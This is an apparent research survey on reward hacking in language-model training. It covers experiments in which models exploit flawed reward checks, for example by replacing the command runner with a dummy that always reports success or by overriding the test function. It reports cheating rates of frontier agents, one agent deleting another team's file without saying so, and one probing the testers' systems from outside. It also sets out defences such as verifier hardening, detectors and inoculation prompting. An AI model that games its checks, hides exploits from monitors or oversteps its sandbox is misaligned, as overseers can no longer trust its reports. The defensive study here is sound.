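Many training procedures include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Golechha and colleagues found that with a strong penalty of this kind, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo used the exploit while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The Anthropic experiment had not reported this. Without the penalty, Olmo more often discussed the exploit openly, and it also misbehaved more on the other tests. A developer who relied on reading the model's reasoning would have missed much of the hacking in the strong-penalty run, even though that run looked better behaved.

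#### Hacking without wider misbehaviour

In both experiments, the researchers told the models about the exploits. Another group trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning alone and left them to find exploits. Nearly all the environments involved software work, but they required many different exploits. Some tests were designed to require careful thought to bypass. GPT-OSS bypassed them by replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

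GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. Both GPT-OSS and Kimi tried exploits more often in new environments. In one of these, the trained model became steadily more likely to game a test of computing speed. Yet their scores on the six misconduct tests stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. The researchers tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by adding a prompt that called reward hacking terrible. Reward hacking dipped but soon rose again, and the models' other behaviour did not change.

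The models had not learned to seek reward thoroughly either. In unfamiliar environments, they often tried the first exploit they generated and then stopped, even when looking through the files would have revealed an easy one. The group concluded that the models had learned a collection of techniques and a mild tendency to use them.

#### What differs between the experiments

| | Anthropic | AISI | Reinforcement learning alone |
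|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A pretrained Anthropic model | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 |
| Source of the exploits | Documents or hints | Documents or hints | The model's own attempts |
| Environments | Anthropic's own coding environments | Contest problems with three planted exploits | Many coding environments and many exploits |
| Wider misbehaviour | On all six tests | Mostly on one or two tests | Almost none |

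The documents may explain part of the difference. They present exploits as a single recognisable kind of behaviour, which the model may associate with bad characters. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of their four models behave worse. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such effect. But the documents can't explain all of the difference, since some misbehaviour also appeared when the models had only hints.

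The choice of model may also matter, because OpenAI and Kimi's developer had already trained their models to behave well, whereas Anthropic's experiment started before that stage. That training did not make broad misalignment impossible, since GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 became broadly misaligned when the third group trained them to imitate bad examples. The number of tricks may matter as well. Repeating a few may lead a model to see itself as a cheat, while learning many may lead it to treat them as ordinary technical skill. This explanation fits AISI's results better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's production environments were probably varied too.

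None of the three groups changed these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. In all three experiments, rewarding exploits led to more exploits. Broad misconduct followed only under some conditions, and developers can't yet predict whether a given training run will meet them.

### How often current models exploit flaws

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes regular tests of finished models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team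 was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference between 0.8 and 1.1 percent means little, because a single attempt could account for it when there are only a few hundred runs. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too large to be chance, so developers' choices affect how often a finished model cheats.

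OpenAI's models look worse in tests of computer hacking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within stated rules. A language model read the record of each attempt and checked for actions that broke the rules. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8 to 14.1 percent of attempts. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the language model checking the records can miss cases. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

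In the most serious case, a mistake by the testers made a task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to pass, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This fits Rogero's finding that models may cheat more severely when easier routes are blocked.

Asking the models about their conduct did not reliably reveal their cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

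Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. A stern prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the warnings. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system, which may be harder to notice.

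#### Why a low test score does not settle what happens in training

A model that seeks reward should cheat least when it suspects it is being tested. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* cites earlier work showing that models which remark that they are being tested appear safer than they are. Such remarks roughly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise them, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested.

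Test scenarios may also be easier than training tasks, and most models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* exploited flaws more often in harder games. The tested model is a finished product with safety training, whereas the late version of o3 that broke its promise in 87 percent of cases had no safety training.

Even if the 0.8 percent rate is accurate, it would be enough for an exploit to spread. Eight or so exploits in every thousand attempts have little effect on a test score, but in training each one earns reward. Some of the words that Prime Intellect rewarded spread to half of the stories from starting rates below 0.8 percent.

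## Repairing the reward checks

An exploit can spread only while the reward check accepts it, so developers try to *harden* their checks, that is, to block exploits without rejecting correct solutions. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first asked three frontier models to pass the checks of 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work or seeing the checks' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 percent.

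Many of these environments had more than one flaw. One task was to install a virtual display driver so that `xrandr` lists three screen resolutions. Some attempts installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process, and some replaced `xrandr` with a script that prints the three resolutions. A repair that blocks one of these tricks still allows the other two. In another task, a service had to wait until a disk was ready. An agent wrote the required setting as a comment, which has no effect, and passed because the check only searched for the setting's text.

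A language model judge separated exploits from honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they reviewed 49 of the environments by hand. The number of environments is less certain, because *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same 3,632 exploits but counted 323 hackable environments out of 1,968. All the additional environments belong to the Terminal Bench family, whose collections overlap, so the two papers probably handled duplicates differently.

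### Separating the check from the workspace

The most damaging exploits change something the check runs. A model can replace the Python interpreter with a program that writes a passing reward, or leave a process running that swaps the test script when it appears. Both exploits fail if the check runs in a fresh sandbox that receives only the files the model was asked to produce. Harbor (2026), a system for running agent tasks, added this as an option in May. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement for code repairs, and *Maco-RL* restores protected test files before scoring.

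A check that runs in a separate environment can't examine the processes the model started, because they aren't copied over with the files. If the task is to start a web server, the check has to start the server again from the copied files and can't determine whether the model ever started it.

Zeng and colleagues automate the choice of which files to copy by running the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment and recording which files change. Their first list usually includes the whole working folder so that correct solutions don't lose a file they need, but it also lets some harmful files through. In a task to fix Astropy, an astronomy library, a model's own test files could still replace the real ones.

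### Attack and repair

After separation, an attacker and a fixer take turns. For most tasks, both are GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker relative of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The attacker sees the check's full code and gets three attempts to pass without doing the task. If one passes, a judge decides whether it was an exploit or an honest solution. The fixer then changes the check, the environment or the list of copied files, and the next attack targets the repaired version. This continues until the attacks stop working, for at most 15 rounds.

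In one example from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, the model has to fix a program that manages several worker processes. At shutdown, the program should give the workers time to finish and then kill any that do not respond.

| Round | Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forge the messages that workers log when they shut down | Watch the actual processes, and copy only the program file |
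| 2 | Rewrite the unresponsive worker so that it exits by itself | Check that this worker stays alive until shortly before the deadline |
| 3 | Start fake processes that carry the workers' names | Check how each process responds to signals |
| 4 | Generate new worker scripts that imitate these responses | Run the program as a user who can't modify the worker scripts |

The next three attacks failed and the loop stopped. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that could also read the check's code, had exploited the original version in all three attempts. It failed to exploit the final version in three attempts and still solved the task honestly every time.

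### Keeping correct solutions valid

A fixer could block every exploit by rejecting everything, so each repair has to pass three gates:

1. In the *patch review*, a model compares the old and new versions. It rejects repairs that weaken a real test, hide the tests or change what counts as completing the task.
2. In the *replay*, every known good solution runs again and has to pass.
3. In the *fresh blind solve*, a model attempts the task from the instruction alone, without seeing the check or the reference solution, and has to pass.

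If a repair fails, the fixer gets the reason and tries again. Solutions from successful blind solves join the collection for later replays.

The blind solve can catch a fault that the replay misses. In a task to write a command-line image classifier, one repair shortened the list of copied files, and all 11 known solutions still passed. A new solution then failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The fixer put the file back and kept its new tests.

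Zhong and colleagues found by accident that repairs can block honest solutions when the reference solution is the only one they are required to accept. They were hardening KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics chips. Their final checks blocked every exploit in the evaluation but also rejected every honest solution. One repair had disabled `load_inline`, the standard function for loading custom code, which the reference solution did not use. After receiving the rejected solutions, the fixer relaxed two repairs. Honest solutions then passed again, and the exploits still failed.

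On Terminal Bench, the same team did have a model attempt each task after a repair, yet the success rate of honest attempts fell from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. In a task about debugging a logistic regression, for example, a new test compared the program's gradients with a reference. The test blocked programs that faked their results, but it also rejected correct programs that added regularisation, a common technique against overfitting.

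The three gates of Zeng and colleagues seem to limit this damage. With all three, the honest success rate of Opus 5 fell only from 93.1 to 91.2 percent, but it fell to 71.2 percent when the fixer worked without any. Removing only the replay lowered the rate to 87.6 percent. Removing only the patch review or only the blind solve did not lower it, so the gates partly duplicate one another. Differences in models and tasks may also explain some of the improvement over the earlier paper.

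### Weaker repairers and stronger attackers

Developers want today's models to protect checks against the more capable models that will be trained next. Zeng and colleagues tested whether this works on 102 Terminal Bench tasks that Luna had hardened. Opus 5 attacked each task three times under each condition, including one where it received hints about eight publicly known exploits and another where it could read the check's code.

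| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks with hints | Attacks with the check's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Attacks without hints most closely resemble ordinary training, where the model usually can't read the check. Their success rate fell by 58 points, but about 40 of those points came from separation, which doesn't need a model to find exploits. Luna's repairs account for the other 18.

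The effect of Luna's repairs is clearer when Opus 5 could read the code. Separation hardly helped in that case, and the repairs lowered the attack success rate from 96.1 to 63.1 percent, so a weaker model can make a check harder for a stronger one to exploit. But almost two thirds of the attacks still succeeded, which means many flaws remain. The 12.1 percent figure is low partly because the attacker in that case doesn't know where the flaws are.

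A model in training can still find them by trial and error, and it may be more capable than Opus 5. But Opus 5 was told to cheat, and a model doing an ordinary task tries to cheat less often. Zeng and colleagues did not train a model on the hardened tasks, so neither percentage predicts how common exploits would be in training.

The remaining successes were also concentrated in a minority of tasks. Without hints, all three of Opus 5's attacks failed on 84 of the 102 tasks, but about two thirds of its attacks succeeded on the other 18. An exploit that reliable could still become the dominant strategy on those tasks, even though the average success rate across all tasks is low.

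Results were weaker on 155 tasks from SETA, which more closely resemble automatically generated training tasks. The success rate of attacks fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent without hints, and from 98.9 to 74.2 percent with the code. The success rate of honest attempts fell from 95.3 to 90.3 percent. Hardening cost about $1.65 per task in model fees, compared with the $200 or more that developers pay for a task.

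A repair gets through the gates only if Luna can solve the task from the instruction alone, so this method can't harden tasks beyond Luna's ability. False passes do the most harm on those tasks. More spending on the same model can't remove this limit.

### One repair or many

An approach that takes less work is to collect attacks first and then make a single repair. Zeng and colleagues tried this with up to 15 successful attacks per task, all against the separated but otherwise unrepaired version. After a single repair with the three gates in place, Opus 5 succeeded in 83.3 percent of attacks when it could read the code, compared with 63.1 percent after repeated repair. The 72.5 percent in the paper's main text is for a single repair without gates, and that version's honest success rate had dropped to 83.0 percent. The like-for-like comparison, with gates, favours repeated repair more than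 the main text's figure does.

Repeated repair also cost about six times as much ($153 versus $25 for 105 tasks), and some of its advantage may come from the extra effort. But it had already reached 76.8 percent after two rounds, which suggests that the extra effort does not explain the whole advantage.

The Astropy task illustrates another reason. The single repair protected the tests, but they still relied on a NumPy comparison function that submitted code could replace. During repeated repair, the attacker found this weakness after an earlier repair had blocked an easier attack. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote that too, and the fixer then put the comparisons directly into the tests.

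Repair can also continue during training, when the model's own exploits show what needs fixing. Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026) tested this in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* with 256 coding tasks in eight groups. The tasks in each group shared a setup and its flaws. The 4-billion-parameter model had seen examples of exploits before reinforcement learning began.

| When and how the fixer worked | Tasks repaired | Exploits among training attempts | New tasks solved at least once in eight attempts |
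|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Before training, each task separately | 9 | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Before training, repairs copied to similar tasks | 192 | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training, each task separately | 81 | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| During training, repairs copied to similar tasks | 256 | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The search before training found few flaws because the untrained model rarely used them. Copying the repairs for those few flaws to similar tasks prevented nearly all the exploits. Repairing during training added 5 points on new tasks, but that is only 6 of 120 tasks and could be chance. Copying probably works less well on tasks that don't share a setup, though many generated tasks do.

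The timing of repairs mattered much more once the model had learned to use exploits. Lu and colleagues started repairs when a model already used exploits in 88.3 percent of its training attempts. The exploits disappeared from the repaired tasks within two rounds, but after 80 rounds the model still used exploits in 85.7 percent of attempts on new, unrepaired tasks.

Large developers combine both approaches. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi searched before training, then kept reading its model's attempts to guide further repairs. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout the final run, but this figure includes only the exploits Xiaomi recognised. The company also cancelled the reward for those attempts, so the low rate cannot be attributed to the repairs alone.

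### Harder tests from reference solutions

Separation does not help when an honest-looking answer is wrong and the tests are too easy. Suppose a program must add up the distances from every point of a tree-shaped network to its root. Tracing each path separately is fast enough on most random trees, where paths are short, but runs out of time on a long chain. A program that uses this method can pass if the tests don't include such a chain.

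*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generates such tests for programming-contest problems. A language model writes a few small inputs directly. It also writes programs that produce large random inputs, or inputs that lead to each kind of answer, such as "yes" and "no". It then describes several flawed solutions, works out which inputs would make each one fail, and writes programs that generate those inputs.

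Up to eight human-written reference solutions then compute the answers. If two of them give the same answer on more than 90 percent of the inputs, the matching cases become the tests. Generating the tests costs about $0.23 per problem.

He and colleagues measured the quality of the tests by comparing their verdicts with those of the contests' official tests. The following results are for programs that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for the hardest problems. TACO and CodeContests are earlier collections.

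| Tests | Passing programs that are correct | Correct programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 10.8% | 100% |
| TACO | 17.8% | 90% |
| HardTestGen, directly written inputs only | 8.0% | 95% |
| With programs that generate inputs | 47.7% | 95% |
| With inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 55.9% | 95% |

The simplest method, asking a model to write test inputs, gave the worst result. With the full method, the share of passing programs that were correct was three times as high as with TACO, but 44 percent were still wrong. On programs written by people, the full method was slightly less precise than TACO on average but accepted many more of the correct programs.

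After reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, a small model was tested on 105 new ones, with ten attempts at each. Training with the better tests raised the share of problems it solved at least once from 56.2 to 64.8 percent, while training with TACO's tests raised it only to 57.1 percent. Single-attempt success barely changed with either set. In Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, stricter tests gave almost no benefit, but the exercises were short and easy. Test quality may matter mainly on hard problems, which would explain both results, but one run with each set of tests is weak evidence.

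#### When there is no reference solution

He et al. found reference solutions for only 68 percent of the problems they collected and dropped the rest. Tasks invented by a model may have no reference solution.

One substitute is to compare the model's own attempts. If programs that pass the tests give different answers to a new input, at least one must be wrong. In a task from Lu and colleagues, a program has to find the largest value of a formula for a given number. The tests use only 3 and 7, and the answer to both is 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. On 32 tasks with sparse tests, comparing attempts and using the tests this prompted reduced exploits from 22.3 to 2.1 percent of attempts.

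The comparison finds the fault without a reference solution, though it would miss a mistake that every attempt shared. Lu and colleagues still used a reference solution to compute the correct answer for the new test. In a separate experiment, they withheld the reference solutions and accepted a repair if the repaired check still passed earlier attempts that looked honest. This worked about as well, but most of the flaws in that experiment were exposed answers and editable test files, which can be fixed without knowing the right answer. Adding a missing test requires knowing it.

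### Comparing attempts instead of scoring them

Programs can't check some kinds of work, so a model has to judge them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published by Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded the auditor with a score for how concerning its findings were, then tried a pass-or-fail reward on models with a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established.

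The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one, which proved more robust. They also had to train the auditor on some models with nothing hidden, because otherwise it raised too many false alarms. When these made up half of the training, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and almost never raised a false alarm.

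Part of the benefit may come from how group comparison handles unusually high scores. Suppose a judge gives four attempts 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.99, and only the last uses an exploit. Its advantage is +1.73, and all three honest attempts have negative advantages. If each attempt's reward is instead the share of the other attempts it beats, the rewards become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The exploit's advantage falls to +1.34 and the best honest attempt's rises from −0.49 to +0.45, so training now reinforces that attempt too, though still less than the exploit.

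*Pref-GRPO* (2025) isolates this effect in image generation. Training on a judge's scores made the images drift towards a dark style. Converting the same judge's scores into win rates (the share of comparisons each image won) greatly reduced the drift.

Comparisons do not remove a judge's biases. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. A second copy of the trained model criticised each solution before the judge decided. The critic made the judge harder to fool, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. But in early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments.

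### Flaws that the repairing model misses

A loop can repair only the exploits that its attacker finds. In an update to the audit of SWE-bench Verified, Rajan removed three tasks whose supposed exploits were correct fixes, which lowered the hackable share of tasks to 22.4 percent. A stronger attacker then raised that share to 57.8 percent on the same tasks.

Giving the attacker the check's code partly makes up for the attacker's weakness. Opus 5, attacking later with the code, succeeded in 63.1 percent of its attacks when Luna had also seen the code, and in 91.2 percent when Zeng and colleagues had withheld it from Luna. But Luna also wrote the repairs and did the blind solves, and Sol, a related model, judged which attacks counted as exploits. A trick that this family of models classifies as legitimate could therefore get through every stage and never appear in the results.

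Exploits invented by people are one test for such blind spots. The earlier loop of Zhong and colleagues halved the success rate of a stronger model's own attacks on Terminal Bench, but it lowered the success rate of exploits suggested by people only from 50 to 39 percent. The newer method did far better against the same eight suggestions, as the column for attacks with hints shows. All eight hijack the programs that run the check, which separation is designed to prevent, so they do not test whether the loop notices a missing requirement.

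If the reference solution and the check are based on the same misreading of the instruction, the replay preserves the mistake, because every repair must still accept that solution. The patch review and the blind solve start from the instruction, but a similar model may misread it in the same way. Rajan's execution gate has the same weakness because it also relies on the reference solution being correct.

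Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the reward check. One Terminal Bench task requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different environment.

For a large developer, the harder problem may be vetting environments as fast as it produces them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of all training environments, with people deciding on the ones it flagged. By spring 2026 the company had fallen behind on vetting, and in April it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and readmitted them only after repair. Human reviewers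 had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments had stayed in training.

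## Changing the training so that exploits are not learned

Some flawed checks will stay in training after any review, so developers can also change what the model learns from exploits that earn reward. They can lower the reward for an exploit, leave the attempt out of the update, change the prompt used when training on it, or store what the model learns from it in a part of the model that they later delete. All of these methods except changing the prompt need a detector that flags exploits the reward check has accepted.

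### How well detectors find exploits

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three detectors on programming-contest problems. They gave 154 hard problems to coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each problem was in a folder where the agent could read and change the tests, but the researchers withheld up to ten test cases per problem.

The hidden tests flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Of the 14 flagged programs, seven were exploits, such as answers written into the code, and three were shortcuts that worked for only some inputs. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts passed every hidden test. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they could have the same gaps.

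A detector for changed test files flagged six submissions, all from Google's Gemini, and the submitted program was correct every time. In five cases, Gemini had deleted the test file after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up.

The best detector was a language model judge that read the problem and the final program. When GPT-5 was the judge, it missed 17 percent of the exploits and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other programs. But there were only 12 exploits. People also mostly reviewed programs that at least one detector had flagged, so they probably would not have counted an exploit that every detector missed.

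When exploits are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Gabor and colleagues compare their figures with those of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, on more complex tasks. METR found exploits in 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5, or 2.3 percent. Its detection missed 17 percent of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of other attempts. At those rates, 1,000 attempts would produce 19 correct flags and about 45 wrong ones.

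*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a harder test, with 517 longer attempts that average 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the attempts, with instructions to make the exploits hard to notice, and three software engineers checked the attempts. Slightly more than half contain an exploit, and there are 54 kinds of exploit in total.

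The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it saw one attempt at a time and 63 percent when it could compare attempts side by side. These are F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, averaged over the two possible verdicts. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on an evenly split set, so GPT-5.2 did no better than chance on single attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest attempt but missed most of the exploits. The judges were much better at detecting changes to tests than at detecting exploits that depend on context, such as using leaked information.

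Comparison helped more when most attempts in the group were honest, so this kind of detector should work best early in training, before an exploit has spread.

### Penalising or dropping flagged attempts

Suppose, as before, that one of eight attempts passes with an exploit and the seven honest attempts fail. If the detector flags the exploit, the effect on the update depends on the size of the penalty.

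| Treatment of the exploit | Its reward | Its advantage | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 0.25 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Dropped from the group | none | none | 0 |

The small penalty has no effect, because the exploit still earns more than any other attempt and, as with the bonus for "silver", how much more does not matter. A penalty larger than the reward makes the exploit less likely. Dropping the attempt only avoids reinforcing it. If the detector misses the exploit, the result is the one in the first row, whatever the size of the penalty. Penalising the behaviour a monitor detects can also teach a model to misbehave in places the monitor does not cover.

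Small penalties can work when the model often succeeds honestly, since the exploit then earns less than the honest solutions in its group. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a number puzzle. The model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the file that tests it. Qwen2.5-7B was first trained to imitate about 15,600 passing attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2 percent were exploits. Reinforcement learning then raised its exploit rate to 96 percent.

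With any of the penalties, the exploit rate stayed below 20 percent and the model kept getting better at the puzzle. Larger penalties worked better. Telling the model not to change the tests also reduced exploits, but the strictest wording reduced its honest success rate to zero. Removing the o4-mini exploits before the imitation stage worked best. Exploits then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly. Developers who first train a model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, as Echoverse did, could apply the same filter.

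Exploits were unusually easy to detect in this environment. Each one required changing one of the files, so a program could find them all by comparing the files with the originals.

#### Detectors that make mistakes

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes tests with less reliable detectors. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to solve medium and hard programming problems. The environment scored each program by calling the function `run_tests()`, which a program could replace with its own version. Nobody told the model about this flaw, but it learned to exploit it in all ten runs that had no detector.

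The researchers tried two detectors. One was a larger Qwen model acting as a judge, and the other was a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the trained model's internal activations as input. With a penalty from either detector, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the model became much worse at programming than one trained without the flaw.

The researchers simulated detectors that were right 90 or 70 percent of the time by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These matched or beat the real detectors, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. As with reward checks, a model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones. A detector's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Four judges scored about the same beforehand, but the model solved 19.4 percent of test problems after training with the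 more capable GLM 5.1 as judge, compared with 12.7 percent with the original judge.

How accurate a detector has to be depends on how hard the task is. In this environment, a program that runs earns 0.5 points and a correct one earns 3 more. With a penalty of 3 points and a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, an exploit earns 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35 percent of the time earns 1.25, even after penalties for false alarms. More generally, when the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution, honest work pays better only if

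honest solve rate > miss rate + false alarm rate

The 90 percent detector meets this condition on tasks that the model solves more than 20 percent of the time. On a task that the model solves 5 percent of the time, the two error rates would have to total less than 5 percent. None of the judges for METR, *EvilGenie* or Deshpande and colleagues came close to that.

Stronger penalties suppressed reward hacking more, but they could ruin training. When the penalty had double weight and grew with the detector's score, 40 percent of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the exploit at all. When the probe was the detector, dropping flagged attempts was safer than penalising them, because penalties made the probe less reliable, but models in some runs still learned the exploit. Dropping had no advantage over penalising when the judge was the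 detector.

The researchers then combined what had worked: easier tasks, a detector that flags more readily, and either a stronger judge or a probe that drops attempts. They tested the combination in two other environments. In one, the model gave medical advice and earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The stronger judge reduced how often it did this by 23.2 percentage points with no loss of performance. In the other, the model wrote short biographies and earned reward for detail, which it learned to invent. The judge lowered the rate of invention by 86.2 points, but the probe lowered it by only 9. The probe caught 68 percent of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

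Despite the medical result, the researchers conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier workshop version of the study, had more favorable results. Its best interventions matched the performance of a model trained without the flaw and did not significantly increase reward hacking, though results varied between runs.

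### Inoculation prompting

If the training prompt is an ordinary request for working code, rewarding an exploit teaches the model to answer ordinary requests with exploits. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead trains the model with a prompt that permits or requests the exploit, then deploys it with the ordinary prompt.

Asking for the exploit in the training prompt can limit what the model learns in two ways. A model that follows instructions already gives the exploit a fairly high probability when asked for it, so the update has less to change. Whatever the model does learn is tied to a request that users will rarely make. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as cutting the connection between the flawed part of the reward and the model's behaviour in use. Permission also removes a reason for the model to generalise to other misconduct, since a model that cheats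 on request has not broken any rule. This fits with what MacDiarmid and colleagues found: the method largely prevented wider misbehaviour, although the model kept hacking.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with imitation training. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. For some models, the training prompt included an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". Given the ordinary prompt after training, these models wrote more correct programs and fewer exploits than a model trained without such an instruction. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, probably because the faulty programs still taught it correct syntax. Unrelated instructions, such as one about formatting, worked much less well.

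The method also worked better with prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training, which supports the first of the two explanations. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five settings. In the fifth, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions and ignored all the prompts. Small differences in wording also mattered, since telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked well to reduce flattery, but telling it to "respond" that way was much less effective. The developer also has to know what the bad behaviour is to ask for it.

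#### Changing the prompt only for the update

In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so a prompt that asks for exploits produces more of them and leaves fewer honest attempts to learn from. When Khalifa and colleagues used inoculation prompting, the model's honest success rate fell early in training and only partly recovered.

*Recontextualisation* avoids this by using two prompts. The model works under the ordinary prompt, and the training procedure substitutes the permissive one when it calculates the update. In the DeepChem task, the model would see only the bug report while it worked, but the update would be calculated as if the report had ended with permission to fix only the reported case.

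A possible drawback is that the model learns from attempts it would not have made under the permissive prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned to imitate wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When asked about other subjects under the same prompt, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6 percent if it had learned from another model's. The effect may be weaker for recontextualisation, because swapping prompts creates a smaller mismatch than swapping models.

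The same paper shows that inoculation can hide misbehaviour. GPT-4.1 models that had learned to write insecure code under an inoculation prompt also misbehaved under some harmless prompts, including one that only told them to be truth-seeking. A developer who tested such a model without any special prompt could miss the problem.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and describes its protection against reward hacking itself as only partial.

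### Gradient routing

A training update normally changes weights throughout the model, so what the model learns from exploits mixes with what it learns from honest work. Gradient routing controls which weights each attempt can change. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called GRAFT, which freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new weights, called adapters, to every layer. The *retain* adapter is meant to learn the task, and the *forget* adapter the exploits. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the two adapters increase the parameter count by 0.7 percent.

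1. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on.
2. Attempts that the detector does not flag update both adapters.
3. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength.
4. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

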